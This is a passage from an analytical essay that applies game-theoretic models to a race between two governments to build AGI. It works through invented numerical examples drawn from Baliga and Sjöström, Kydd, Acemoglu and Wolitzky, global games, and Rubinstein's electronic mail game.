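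c* = (1 − F(c*))μ + F(c*)d.

The first term on the right is positive, so c* is greater than F(c*)d, which contradicts the multiplier condition. If the two governments have different cut-offs, the same argument applies to the lower one. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which everybody races, which always exists here because even the highest cost is below d.

In the example, F(c) is c/4, so F(c)d is 1.25c and the condition holds at every cost. It would still hold with fewer believers. If μ were 0.01, only one possible government in 400 would be a believer, and everyone would still race, although the spread would take 21 steps instead of nine. If μ were exactly zero, there would be an equilibrium in which everyone held. Because even a tiny share of believers changes the prediction this much, the theorem's assumptions deserve a close look.

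### Where the spread stops

Suppose instead that F(c) is (c/4)², so costs still run from 0 to 4 but low ones are rarer. With μ and d as before, only 0.25 per cent of possible governments are believers. Their presence moves the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.212, which raises the share that races to 0.28 per cent. The next step adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and racing stops spreading at a share near 0.3 per cent.

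Racing stops spreading in this example because too few governments have costs just above those of the believers. The example also has fewer believers than the one with evenly spread costs, but raising μ to 0.89 brings believers back to 5 per cent, and racing still stops spreading, now at 12 per cent. When costs are evenly spread, a small risk would persuade as many governments as there are believers, and there are as many again just above those. When low costs are rare, a government with a middling cost can assume that every government readier to race than itself will do so, and still think it unlikely to meet one of them.

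Even if the spread of racing stops early, both governments may end up racing. In the second example, everyone racing is still an equilibrium, because each government would want to race if it expected the other to. If something other than this chain of reasoning, such as a panic in the press, convinced both that the chance of the other racing was above a tipping point of about 61 per cent, the same rule would raise that chance to 100 per cent.

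### A few greedy states

The political scientist Andrew Kydd had modelled the spiral earlier, in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), with only two kinds of state, greedy states that want to expand and security seekers that want to be safe. Before either state acts, each gathers some unreliable private intelligence about the other, so some security seekers are trusting and others are fearful. States then decide whether to build weapons and, later, whether to attack. Each state is unsure what its rival wants and what its rival thinks of it. When it sees the rival build, it cannot tell whether the motive is greed or fear, and Kydd shows that it can become more suspicious without any psychological bias. But security seekers can sometimes show that they are not greedy by not building, and they are especially likely to do so if they are weak or if a race would be expensive for them.

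As Baliga and Sjöström observe, fear does not spread in Kydd's model as it does in the 2004 model. Security seekers have no reason to arm against greedy states if those are rare enough, and the model has no half-greedy states to pass the fear on. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) use a simpler version in which the same two kinds of player choose once, at the same time. Peace is an equilibrium as long as each side's chance of being bad is below a cut-off.

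Suppose 5 per cent of possible governments are believers and the rest all have a net cost of 2, roughly the average in the even spread. With the earlier numbers, a government with that cost races only if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above (2 − 0.2)/(5 − 0.2), or 37.5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of a believer is well below that, so the sceptics can all hold. The share of believers and the typical cost are about the same as in the nine-step example, but the outcome can be the opposite.

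Racing can fail to spread among the sceptics even when their costs differ slightly. If both governments know there is a 99 per cent chance that any rival's cost is between 1.9 and 2.1, the spread cannot start. Sceptics with a cost of 1.9 would need a 35 per cent chance of the rival racing before they raced themselves, and at most 1 per cent of rivals are readier to race than they are. Baliga and Sjöström's result therefore depends on governments being quite unsure how reluctant an ordinary rival is, as well as on a small chance that the rival is a believer.

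Which version suits AGI depends on the kinds of rival that governments think they might face. If a leadership either becomes convinced about AGI or ignores it, Kydd's two kinds are a fair description, and a small chance that the rival is convinced does little harm. If the rival might put the odds of a decisive prize at one in five, one in twenty or one in a hundred, there are more intermediate cases through which fear can spread. Belief in AGI does seem to come in degrees, which favours Baliga and Sjöström's version. But their multiplier condition also requires the nearly convinced to be common enough, which may not be true even if belief comes in degrees.

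### Governments that would never race

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, every government would race if it were sure its rival would. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, note that governments that would hold even then can stop the cascade before it reaches everybody. Suppose that net costs are spread evenly between 0 and 6 instead of 0 and 4, with d still at 5. One possible government in six now has a cost above d and would never race. Each extra percentage point of risk now persuades only 0.8 per cent of possible governments to race, so each increase is smaller than the last. Racing starts with the 3.3 per cent who are believers and stops spreading at 17 per cent of possible governments.

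There are still five times as many racers as believers. But sceptics with a net cost above 1 can safely hold, whereas every sceptic had to race in the original example.

The governments that never race for AGI include those that hardly believe in it (a q below 0.5 per cent in the previous section's main example). A government that thinks its rival may be one of these has less to fear, so it would help if outright disbelief were common and known to be common.

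### When doubt varies instead of cost

Treating belief in AGI as a lower net cost of racing is convenient but slightly wrong. In the 2004 model, a government's private cost of racing is the same whether or not its rival races, which Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge is restrictive. But a government that believes more strongly in AGI expects both more benefit from winning and more harm from losing. If the harm from losing exceeds the benefit from winning, the stronger belief matters most when the rival is racing.

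The spread can be recalculated with the stakes of the previous section (W = 50, L = 200, s = 1 and c = 2) if the private information is now q, the chance that a crash programme would yield the prize. A government then races if

(1 − p) × 50q + p × (200q + 1) ≥ 2.

Suppose q is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 4.1 per cent. Believers are the governments with q above 4 per cent, just under 3 per cent of the total. The share that races rises from 3 per cent to 13, then 39, 72, 92 and 98, approaching 100. Every government in this example ends up racing, even though none of them, believers included, gives AGI as much as a one in twenty chance.

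If the range of q is extended down to zero, about one possible government in eight would never race, but 84 per cent still do. Extending the range contains the spread less than it did when costs varied, because fear now has more effect on the governments in the middle. The shape of the distribution matters more. Suppose q again runs from 0.5 to 4.1 per cent but high estimates are rare, with the share of governments above any value proportional to the square of that value's distance from the top. Racing then stops spreading at 0.1 per cent of governments.

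The stakes are invented, so these figures do not predict anything about real governments. But they do show that fear can spread even among governments that all think AGI is unlikely. Whether it spreads depends on how their doubts are distributed, which a government would find very hard to observe in a rival.

### If one side's position is public

The spread needs uncertainty on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström show that it cannot occur in their 2004 model if either side's preferences are common knowledge.

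In the example with costs spread evenly from 0 to 4, suppose everyone knows that country B's net cost is 1. If only believers in country A race, B faces a 5 per cent risk, which would make it race only if its cost were below 0.44, so it holds. A can work this out, and unless A is a believer, it has no reason to race against a rival that will hold. The chain therefore stops at the second step, even if A's own cost is secret. The same is true if B's publicly known cost is anywhere above 0.44, which covers 89 per cent of the range.

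This is encouraging, because one government with visible and believable doubts could be enough. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so both sides also have to expect restraint. The other side must not be too likely to be a believer either. With a publicly known cost of 1, B would race if it put the chance of A being a believer above about 17 per cent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress that peace in their model requires trust in both directions. A player whom everyone knows to be peaceful will still act aggressively if the other is likely enough to be bad, and the other will anticipate this and do the same. B's doubts must also be common knowledge, so it is not enough for A to learn of them secretly.

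### Independent costs and a shared estimate

The independence assumption means that a believer and a sceptic give the same odds that their rival is a believer. Baliga and Sjöström defend the assumption by pointing to motives specific to one country or leader, such as the prestige of leading a nuclear state or the need to please an important constituency. Some reasons for wanting AGI are also of this kind, such as a president having made an expensive promise or having a relative in the chip business.

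Beliefs about the technology itself are less likely to be independent. Scientists in both countries read much of the same research and can try many of the same systems. A government that has just become more hopeful about AGI has some reason to think its rival has too, so it fears the rival more just as racing looks more attractive. Baliga and Sjöström think their result would still hold if some common influence affected both sides, as long as enough difference remained between them. When nearly all the variation comes from evidence that both sides see, the reasoning changes and requires a different model.

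The two governments must also agree on F and know that they agree. In the nine-step example, each must put the share of believers at 5 per cent and know that the other does too. The figure need not be accurate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their model works the same way whether the chance of a bad opponent is the true one or only what the other player thinks it is, provided that both know the figure. An exaggerated fear of believers could therefore start the same process as a justified one, if each government knew that the other shared it.

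### How many steps governments take

Baliga and Sjöström show that when the multiplier condition holds, players can arrive at racing by repeatedly ruling out actions that no longer make sense. Believers rule out holding. Knowing this, the sceptics most ready to race rule it out too, and so on through the table. This justifies the outcome more strongly than most equilibria can be justified, because neither player has to guess which of several outcomes the other expects. But it requires governments to follow every step of the reasoning.

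A government with a net cost of 3.5 has to reason that its rival has reasoned through eight earlier steps. If everyone instead stops at the third step, 18 per cent race, and a government with a cost of 3.5 is right to hold. The chain gets longer as believers get rarer, so a cabinet has to reason through the most steps in the theorem's most striking cases. Experiments are needed to show how far people follow such chains in practice.

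Even a short chain can do damage, though. Two steps beyond the believers more than triple the share of racers in the main example, and that is enough to make a sceptic race if it would lose fairly little by racing.

### If one government can see the other move

"Simultaneous" here means that neither government sees the other's choice before making its own. Choices made months apart could still count as simultaneous if crash programmes are secret.

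Suppose instead that A moves first and B sees what A has done. If A races, B will race too, because every possible cost is below d. A then has no chance of an unopposed lead, so racing gives it −c. If A holds, B will race only if it is a believer, so A's expected loss is 5 per cent of 5, or 0.25. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 4, A races only if its cost is below 0.25, which is true of about 6 per cent of possible governments, compared with 100 per cent when neither can see the other's move. Both hold in 89 per cent of cases.

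This argument follows Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who compare the two orders of play in their two-type model. They find that when misreadings are rare, moving in sequence favours peace, because the first player knows that aggression will be met in kind and that restraint will probably be recognised. This is contrary to the common idea that a first move sparks conflict. Moving in sequence undermines peace only when the first player has enough reason to fear that its restraint will look like aggression.

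When costs are spread evenly and B mistakes restraint for a crash programme 5 per cent of the time, the share of first movers that race rises from 6 to 12 per cent, which is still far from a certain race. So a government that can recognise a rival's crash programme in time to answer it has much less to fear from a small chance that the rival is a believer. Racing is likely to spread dangerously mainly when a programme could stay hidden or unrecognised until it was too late to respond. Cheap talk between governments before they act may also stop racing from spreading, and Baliga and Sjöström's second theorem gives much more reason for hope about this than their first.

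### Playing again and again

A race to AGI would probably involve a series of decisions, with budgets to renew each year. This gives a government a new reason to hold off, because starting a programme now may provoke a rival to start one later.

*Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016), a doctoral thesis in economics, models two states playing a version of the 2004 game that never ends. Some types of state never arm. After the first period, the other types hold back as long as neither state has armed, and arm permanently once either has. Each state therefore weighs the fear of being left behind against the fear of setting off a race. If states value the next period more than half as much as the present one, there is an equilibrium in which no sceptic arms in the first period and even some believers hold back.

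In the example where costs run from 0 to 6 and one possible government in six never races, Balsgaard's formula gives a first-year racing share of 0.9 per cent if each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before. The share was 17 per cent in the single game, and believers alone make up 3.3 per cent of possible governments.

He also finds that governments that never race have opposite effects in the two games. If d falls from 5 to 3, half of all possible governments never race. In the single game, the share that races then falls from 17 to 6 per cent, because governments have less to fear. In the repeated game, it rises from 0.9 to 2 per cent, because a believer is more likely to face a rival that won't race in response. Balsgaard concludes that states should restrain themselves only if others do, while still trying to reduce suspicion.

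He offers the model as an explanation of why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were nine in 2015. The model fits this record, but so do other scholars' explanations that he mentions, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and domestic politics. He also proves only that the cautious equilibrium exists, not that states would settle on it.

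Repeated interaction can make things worse when governments misread each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat their sequential game with the players taking turns to move first, and assume that each player cares only about the current round. If both players can see when a peaceful move has been misread, two peaceful players eventually learn that the other is peaceful and stay at peace. If only the player who misread the move knows what it saw, one error can cause permanent conflict. For example, if B mistakes A's ordinary research for a crash programme and starts its own, A does not know that B is responding to anything.

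Kydd argued in a later book that spirals between security seekers should make up only a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree for a single encounter, but find that in a long relationship needless conflict can remain quite likely even as misreadings become extremely rare. Two governments watching each other's AI programmes could therefore benefit from disclosing what they think they have seen the other do, as well as what they are doing themselves.

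The threat of retaliation deters only if the victim will still be able to retaliate, and if AGI is a decisive prize, the loser by definition will not be. A government that expects AGI within two years therefore has little reason to worry about a rival's response in year five. Two sceptics who expect many more years of ordinary competition do have reason to worry about retaliation, so repeated interaction should restrain them most, but it cannot assure either of them that the other also expects those years.

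## When both governments estimate the same prize imperfectly

Nobody knows q, the probability that a crash programme would yield the decisive prize, but governments A and B both estimate it largely from the same research. If A's advisers estimate 2 per cent, A can assume that B's advisers have reached a similar figure. This seems reassuring, because a government that doubts AGI on the evidence can expect its rival to have seen similar evidence. When costs were independent, a reluctant government had to allow for every kind of rival.

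Economists call this situation a *global game*, meaning a game in which each player sees a slightly inaccurate private signal of the same underlying payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that, with two players and two actions, even tiny errors in the signals can leave only one reasonable way to play a game that would otherwise have two equilibria. Others have since applied the method to bank runs and currency crises, in which people also act on what they expect others to do. The application to a race for AGI here is an illustration and uses the same invented stakes as before (W = 50, L = 200, s = 1 and c = 2).

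### Closing in from both ends

As before, a government that puts q below 0.5 per cent will always hold, and one that puts it above 4 per cent will always race. Between these values, the best choice depends on what the rival does. If both governments knew q exactly and it fell in this range, they could settle on either holding or racing.

Now suppose that each government has only an estimate of q. Before doing any research, each knew only that q lay somewhere in a wide range. Each takes its own estimate as q and knows that the rival's estimate is scattered around its own with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the two differ by less than half a point about two times in three.

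A government with an estimate of 3.9 per cent, just short of a believer's, sees a 42 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is above 4 per cent. At 3.9 per cent, even a 1 per cent chance of facing a racing rival is enough to make it race. The same reasoning applies to every government with an estimate above 3.24 per cent. Once those governments are all sure to race, governments with estimates a little below 3.24 per cent have to race too.

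Caution spreads upwards in the same way. A government at 0.6 per cent would race only if it were at least 89 per cent sure that its rival would. It sees a 42 per cent chance that the rival is below 0.5 per cent and certain to hold, so it holds. Repeating both arguments gives:

| Round | Certain to hold below | Certain to race above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 3.24% |
| 2 | 0.96% | 2.68% |
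| 3 | 1.05% | 2.26% |
| 4 | 1.11% | 1.94% |
| 8 | 1.18% | 1.35% |

The two columns meet at 1.2 per cent. A government races if its estimate is higher than this and holds if it is lower. With smaller errors, the columns would take more rounds to meet but would meet at the same point. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) proves this for a broad class of such games.

### An even chance

The threshold can be found without going through the rounds. Consider a government whose estimate is exactly at the threshold. It had no prior idea of q, and its own estimate is as likely to be too high as its rival's. It therefore has no reason to think that it is the more hopeful of the two, and gives an even chance to the rival's estimate being higher, in which case the rival races. At even odds, racing is worth ½μ − c and holding is worth −½d, so racing is better when

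μ + d > 2c.

With these stakes, that means 250q + 1 > 4, or q above 1.2 per cent.

This calculation ignores what a government can infer from its rival's decision to race. If the rival is racing, its scientists probably found something encouraging, which is a reason to revise one's own estimate upwards. Because losing is so much worse than winning is good, this inference lowers the threshold to about 1.1 per cent when the estimates are as scattered as in the table. The difference disappears as the estimation errors shrink.

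Two governments that each put the chance of AGI at 2 per cent will therefore race. Each thinks the other is about 95 per cent likely to race, and is right to race given that belief. Either would lose 1 by racing alone. When both race, each loses 2, although both would have had 0 if neither had raced.

The result is the same even if each government knows the other's view almost perfectly. Suppose that every estimate is within 0.05 of a percentage point of the truth, and that both governments estimate 2 per cent. A then knows that B's estimate is at most 2.1 per cent, so B is not a believer. A also knows that B knows that A's estimate is at most 2.2 per cent, and each further level of "knows that" raises the limit by another 0.1. After about twenty levels, the limit is high enough that a believer is possible. It is therefore never common knowledge that neither side is a believer, and the elimination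 argument can start from that possibility.

In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) call this a "remote influence". In their version of Rousseau's hunt, each hunter looks around and estimates the number of hares in the forest. If there are enough hares, nobody should hunt the stag. A hunter who sees somewhat fewer hares may still give up on the stag because another hunter may think that a third hunter has given up.

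Morris and Shin note that even a "grain of doubt" about the other player can have large consequences here, and that van Damme later connected this with Schelling's work on surprise attack. Schelling found that fears did not multiply when both sides could plainly see the basic risks, but here they do, even though each side sees the risks almost as plainly.

A cabinet could behave as the theory predicts without reasoning through twenty levels. Morris and Shin point out that it would reach the same answer with a crude rule, in which it estimates q, assumes the rival is equally likely to race or hold, and picks the better option. At an estimate of 2 per cent, the expected payoff is −1.5 from racing and −2.5 from holding, so the government races. At 1 per cent, the payoffs are −1.75 and −1.5, so it holds. The prediction therefore requires less reasoning than the nine-step chain of the independent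 model, although a cabinet with good reason to expect restraint from its rival would have no obvious reason to adopt the rule.

### Risk dominance

In a symmetric two-player game, an action is *risk dominant* if it is the best choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Van Damme and Carlsson explain its appeal with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

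Holding is a bet of this kind. When q is 2 per cent, a government that holds instead of racing gains 1 if its rival also holds and loses 3 if its rival races, which is why its race threshold was 25 per cent.

If the governments differ, racing is risk dominant when the product of what each would lose by holding alone is larger than the product of what each would lose by racing alone. When only the costs differ, this reduces to μ + d > c_A + c_B, which matches the rule in Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 paper that the outcome depends on the players' combined hostility. Suppose a crash programme costs A 2 and B 3.5. With q at 2 per cent, μ + d is 6 and the costs add up to 5.5, so both race. B would hold if it thought A equally likely to race or hold, but it races because it knows that A is readier to race.

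Adding players can make racing more likely. Van Damme and Carlsson show that a player at the threshold in their stag hunt should treat every number of cooperating opponents as equally likely. Suppose the AGI example has a third government, and one racing rival is enough to do the damage d and deny the others the prize. At the threshold, the chance that neither rival races is then one third instead of one half, and the threshold falls from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent.

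### How much depends on the stakes

In terms of the original symbols, the threshold is

q* = (2c − s)/(W + L).

Keeping W at 50 and c at 2, so that racing is always dominant above 4 per cent, it varies as follows:

| L | s | Holding is dominant below | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.25% | 1% |
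| 200 | 0 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 200 | −1 | 1.5% | 2% |

The two governments at 2 per cent race only if L is above 100, so defeat must be more than twice as bad as victory is good. They would also hold if the programme cost slightly more than 3 instead of 2. If L were 50 and s were 0, each government would do best to hold up to 4 per cent and to race above it, whatever its rival did, so fear of the rival would not change its choice. If losing an AGI race would be roughly as bad as winning would be good, and failed programmes do little harm, this mechanism should therefore have little effect.

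The result also requires racing to be dominant at some possible estimates and holding to be dominant at others. If s is 2 or more, a rival's programme does enough damage without AGI that no estimate makes holding dominant. Elimination can then start only from the high estimates. It still forces governments with estimates above the threshold to race, but those with estimates below it could either hold or race.

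The danger of an uncontrolled AGI can deter every government from racing against a rival that is sure to hold. Suppose again that AGI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 500, which both governments would bear if either raced. The expected loss is then 50q, which equals the expected prize, so no government would gain by racing alone. Governments below 1.5 per cent still have to hold, but above that both holding and both racing are equilibria, so the two governments at 2 per cent are no longer forced to race.

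If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent instead, racing becomes dominant for a government whose estimate is above 8 per cent. The chain can start there and continue down to 1.3 per cent, so the governments at 2 per cent race after all. Their choice depends on how a government four times as hopeful would behave, even if both are sure that no such government exists.

This is hard to believe as a description of cabinets, and it also depends on the kind of doubt involved. Van Damme and Carlsson show that hunting the stag can remain an equilibrium if each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare, instead of an imperfect view of the same forest. In the AGI example, a sceptic at 2 per cent can safely hold if it sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival will race for some private reason and expects it to hold otherwise. Van Damme and Carlsson think each kind of uncertainty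 is useful in some cases, and a race for AGI would involve both.

### What everybody can see

The least realistic assumption is that neither government had any prior idea of q. Both can read the same published papers and forecasts, and each knows the other can. Morris and Shin study the effect of adding a public signal to the private ones.

Suppose an international panel publishes an estimate of q with a standard error of half a percentage point, while each government's private research has a standard error of 0.2 points. A government that combines the two sensibly gives the panel's figure a weight of about 14 per cent. But the figure affects whether the government races much more than that weight suggests. If the panel publishes 0.9 per cent, the combined estimate above which the government races rises from 1.2 to about 1.8 per cent. If the panel publishes 1.5 per cent, that threshold falls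 to just under 1 per cent. So a government whose combined estimate is 1.3 per cent in both cases would hold after the first report and race after the second.

This is because the panel's figure is also evidence about the rival's estimate. If the published figure is low and a government's combined estimate is above it, the government suspects that its own scientists were unusually hopeful and that the rival's estimate is probably lower, so it has less to fear. If the published figure is high and the combined estimate is below it, the government suspects that its scientists were unusually pessimistic and that the rival's estimate is probably higher, so it has more to fear.

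Morris and Shin call this extra influence the publicity multiplier. Their evidence includes a study by Michael Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, where the price per viewer is exceptionally high. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay extra for big audiences sell things like beer and computers, which people value more if others buy them too. Unlike battery makers, these advertisers benefit when viewers know that others have seen the same ad.

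A very accurate public signal brings back more than one equilibrium. Morris and Shin show that there is a single threshold only if the private signals are accurate enough compared with the public one. If the error in the public signal halves, the private errors must fall to roughly a quarter of their previous size to preserve a single threshold. Suppose the panel's error were also 0.2 of a percentage point and its figure were 1.2 per cent. There would then be one equilibrium in which nearly everyone below 4 per cent held, and another in which nearly everyone above 0.5 per cent raced.

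This is an improvement for two governments at 2 per cent, since holding becomes possible again. But it creates a new danger at 1 per cent, where two governments that would have held under the single threshold might now race. Better secret research in both countries restores the single threshold, under which governments at 2 per cent are certain to race.

So 1.2 per cent is better read as a benchmark than as a forecast. Real governments share much public information about AI, so there may be two equilibria, with no way to tell from the payoffs which will occur. Morris and Shin also concede that it is hard to defend the literal assumption that players have common knowledge of how everyone's signals arise. Under that assumption, a cabinet would have to know how accurate its rival's scientists are, and know that the rival knew this.

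Baliga and Sjöström object to the global-games approach for a different reason. As the errors vanish, each player becomes very sure of the other's payoffs, which Baliga and Sjöström find implausible in many conflicts. They show that a single equilibrium can also arise when players are very unsure of each other, provided that their types are spread widely enough. Correlation between types strengthens the spiral by making a government that is almost a believer more afraid that its rival is one, but very strong correlation can leave too little uncertainty for the spiral to determine the outcome.

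They also find that similar estimates don't help if racing is a strategic substitute, because two opportunists may be unable to tell which of them should back down. A visible difference between them can settle this, since the keener one then races and the other backs down.

### Temptation and fear

The condition μ + d > 2c combines two motives, temptation and fear. If the rival holds, a government gains μ − c by racing, which measures temptation. If the rival races, the government is better off by d − c if it races too than if it holds, which measures fear. Racing is risk dominant when the sum of the two is greater than zero, so a strong fear can outweigh a negative temptation, as it does at 2 per cent, where the temptation is −1 and the fear is 3.

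*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) bases a model of war on the same division. Two neighbouring armed groups decide in each period whether to attack. Peace gives each group a steady income. An attack ends the peace for good, and striking first is better than being struck. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace is possible whenever neither would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour, and the loss from being surprised is irrelevant. If each has a slightly different impression of what peace is worth, that loss matters as well. For two equally armed groups, the condition for peace has the same form as μ + d < 2c.

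In the version of the model without estimation errors, more weapons on both sides always help keep the peace because they make war more painful for whoever starts it. With errors, more weapons can make war more likely if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, because they then increase the fear of being attacked faster than they reduce the temptation to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars while nuclear weapons may have kept the peace during the Cold War, since striking first gains almost nothing when both sides have enough warheads.

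AI would resemble the guns if it made defeat more catastrophic without making victory more attractive. Raising L from 200 to 400 leaves the temptation unchanged but lowers the race threshold from 1.2 to 0.67 per cent. AGI would resemble the warheads only if coming second were hardly worse than finishing level.

Inequality makes peace harder to sustain when there are no errors, because the stronger side is more tempted to attack, but it can make peace easier when there are errors. The stronger side then has little to fear, and the weaker side would be beaten whether or not it struck first, so neither gains much from pre-emption. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack on it unprofitable. The journal version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), keeps this result and the one about weapons.

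A government far behind in AI could be in a similar position. If a crash programme could not protect it from the leader, it would save money by holding, and a sceptical leader that knew this could hold too. But a leader confident of winning may have a higher μ than it would in an even contest, and the temptation alone could then be enough to make it race.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel also consider outsiders who step in some time after a war has started. Without estimation errors, the promise of a late rescue makes war more likely, because it shortens the punishment for starting one. With errors, the promise can make war less likely by reducing the fear of being surprised, and it always does so if the victim's disadvantage would otherwise keep growing. People who see AGI as a decisive prize expect the loser's disadvantage to keep growing, so a believable promise that the loser would later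 get access to the technology might work in the same way. If the promise cut L from 200 to 100, the threshold would rise from 1.2 to 2 per cent, and if it also halved W, to 2.4 per cent.

These results concern whether peace is possible. In the war model, attacking is always the best response to an attack, however valuable peace is, so war is always possible if both groups expect it.

### Waiting to see

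So far each government has had to choose once, without seeing what its rival does. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026) let players wait. Each player can join a shared task immediately or wait to see who else has joined before deciding, but joining late earns a smaller reward. If the penalty for joining late is large enough, the option to wait leads more players to join, but it makes the group better off only under some conditions.

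The result does not transfer directly to AGI. It concerns a task that benefits a player only if others join too, and a player who joins cannot withdraw. In an arms race, restraint benefits a government only if others show it too, but a government can abandon restraint at any time, while a crash programme is hard to reverse.

A simpler way to add delay to the AGI example is to suppose that a government can race now, or wait a year and start a programme only if its rival has started one. If it starts late, it suffers a fraction f of the damage d, and the early starter gains the same fraction of the prize. At even odds, racing now beats waiting if f(μ + d) > c. With q at 2 per cent, f would have to be more than one third. If f were only a quarter, the threshold would be 2.8 per cent, and the two governments at 2 per cent would both wait.

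This roughly estimates how quickly a government must be able to detect and respond to a rival's programme for visible moves to favour peace, as they did in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

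## When both doubt AGI but neither can be sure this is understood

Suppose A's president truthfully tells B's president that her government is sceptical about AGI. B's president believes her, and everyone already knows that B is a sceptic. Both governments now know that neither is a believer. This is *mutual knowledge*, which requires only that both sides know a fact. It is not common knowledge, because A may not know whether B's president believed her.

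In the global game, the governments could misjudge the technology as well as each other. Here they agree about the technology. Both put q at 2 per cent, so each has a race threshold of 25 per cent. They are unsure only whether A's position is understood.

### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein devised a game that shows how much the difference can matter. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), he notes that it is closely related to an older puzzle about two generals on separate hilltops. They will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers who may get lost. In the AGI version, holding takes the place of attacking, because it is the choice that goes badly if the other side doesn't make it too.

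The rules, with invented numbers, are as follows:

- There is a 1 per cent chance that A is a believer. A believer races and sends no message.
- Otherwise A is a sceptic, and its computer automatically tells B so.
- B's computer confirms that the message arrived, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on.
- The network loses each message with probability 2 per cent, and the exchange stops at the first loss.

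Both governments know these rules, and each sees only the messages that reach it. After the exchange stops, they choose at the same time whether to race or hold.

Suppose B hears nothing. Either A is a believer, which had a probability of 0.01, or A is a sceptic whose message went missing, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. The chance that A is a believer is therefore

0.01/(0.01 + 0.0198) = 34 per cent.

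This is above 25 per cent, so B races, whatever a sceptical A would do.

Now suppose that A is a sceptic and has sent its message but received no confirmation. Either the network lost A's message, with probability 0.02, or it delivered the message and lost B's reply, with probability 0.98 × 0.02. The chance that B heard nothing is

0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 1/1.98 = 50.5 per cent.

If B heard nothing, it is racing. A therefore faces at least a 50.5 per cent chance that B is racing, so A races too.

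Next, suppose B has received A's message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. B knows that A is a sceptic. But by the same arithmetic there is a 50.5 per cent chance that the confirmation never arrived, and A races without confirmation, so B races too. The same argument applies to A after one confirmation, to B after two messages, and to every later stage. Whoever sent the last message thinks it slightly more likely than not that the message was lost, and already knows that a rival who missed it will race.

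Both governments therefore race no matter how many confirmations they exchange. The average exchange is 50 messages long, including the one that gets lost, so by the end each side usually knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on for dozens of levels.

In this example, being able to exchange reassurances makes the race unavoidable. If the governments had no way to communicate, they could both hold. B would see only a 1 per cent chance that A was a believer, far below its threshold, and A could work this out.

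The governments could also avoid it if they could bind themselves in advance. If they committed to a rule under which a sceptical A always holds and B holds if it receives at least one message, two sceptics would both hold 98 per cent of the time. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, make this point about the generals, who do well if they can be relied on to follow orders. The rule fails if each government must want to follow it at the moment of decision, because a sceptical A without a confirmation would not.

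According to the abstract of *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000), the result holds under more realistic timing of messages and may also hold when players choose whether to communicate. A government therefore might not escape the result by choosing not to reply to messages.

### Where the chain breaks

With these loss rates, the chain can start only if the initial chance that A is a believer is above about 0.66 per cent. If that chance is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, B, on hearing nothing, should put the probability that A is a believer at only about 5 per cent. B can therefore hold, and neither side has a reason to race at any later stage.

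It also requires every later link to work, and those links depend on the 50.5 per cent. Suppose both governments put q at 1 per cent, which raises the race threshold to 60 per cent, and the chance of a believer is 5 per cent. If B hears nothing, the chance that A is a believer is now 72 per cent, so B still races. But A, waiting for a confirmation, puts the chance that B heard nothing at only 50.5 per cent. This is below the threshold, so A does not race and the fear spreads no further. Two sceptics can then hold whenever the first message arrives, which is 98 per cent of the time.

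Racing is risk dominant exactly when the race threshold is below one half, so the e-mail game favours the same action as the global game. Morris and Shin observe that slightly inaccurate private estimates have the same implications as the endless exchange of confirmations. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of computers exchanging messages, because governments cannot make their estimates perfect.

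Even where the chain does break, both governments racing is still an equilibrium. Breaking it only makes restraint possible.

### Why a better network can be worse

One would expect a more reliable network to help. But if messages rarely go missing, a missing message is more likely to mean that nobody sent one. With a 1 per cent chance of a believer, the figures are:

| Share of messages lost | Chance that silence means a believer | Can two sceptics hold? |
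|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | Yes |
| 5% | 17% | Yes |
| 2% | 34% | No |
| 1% | 50% | No |
| 0.1% | 91% | No |

If the loss rate is above about 3 per cent, B can attribute silence to the network. At lower rates, silence alarms B enough to make it race, which starts the chain.

A more reliable network can also remove the protection that came from believers being rare. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a believer, the chain cannot start at a loss rate of 2 per cent, but it does start at a loss rate below 0.3 per cent. However small the chance of a believer, a network that is reliable enough, but still imperfect, will make both governments race. A perfect network would solve the problem, because the first message would create common knowledge.

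The danger of silence depends on what the other side has come to expect. A government that reports its views on AGI every January will cause alarm if it misses a year, even though the same silence would alarm no one if it had never announced its views. This does not make unreliable communication a good policy.

### How near to common knowledge is near enough

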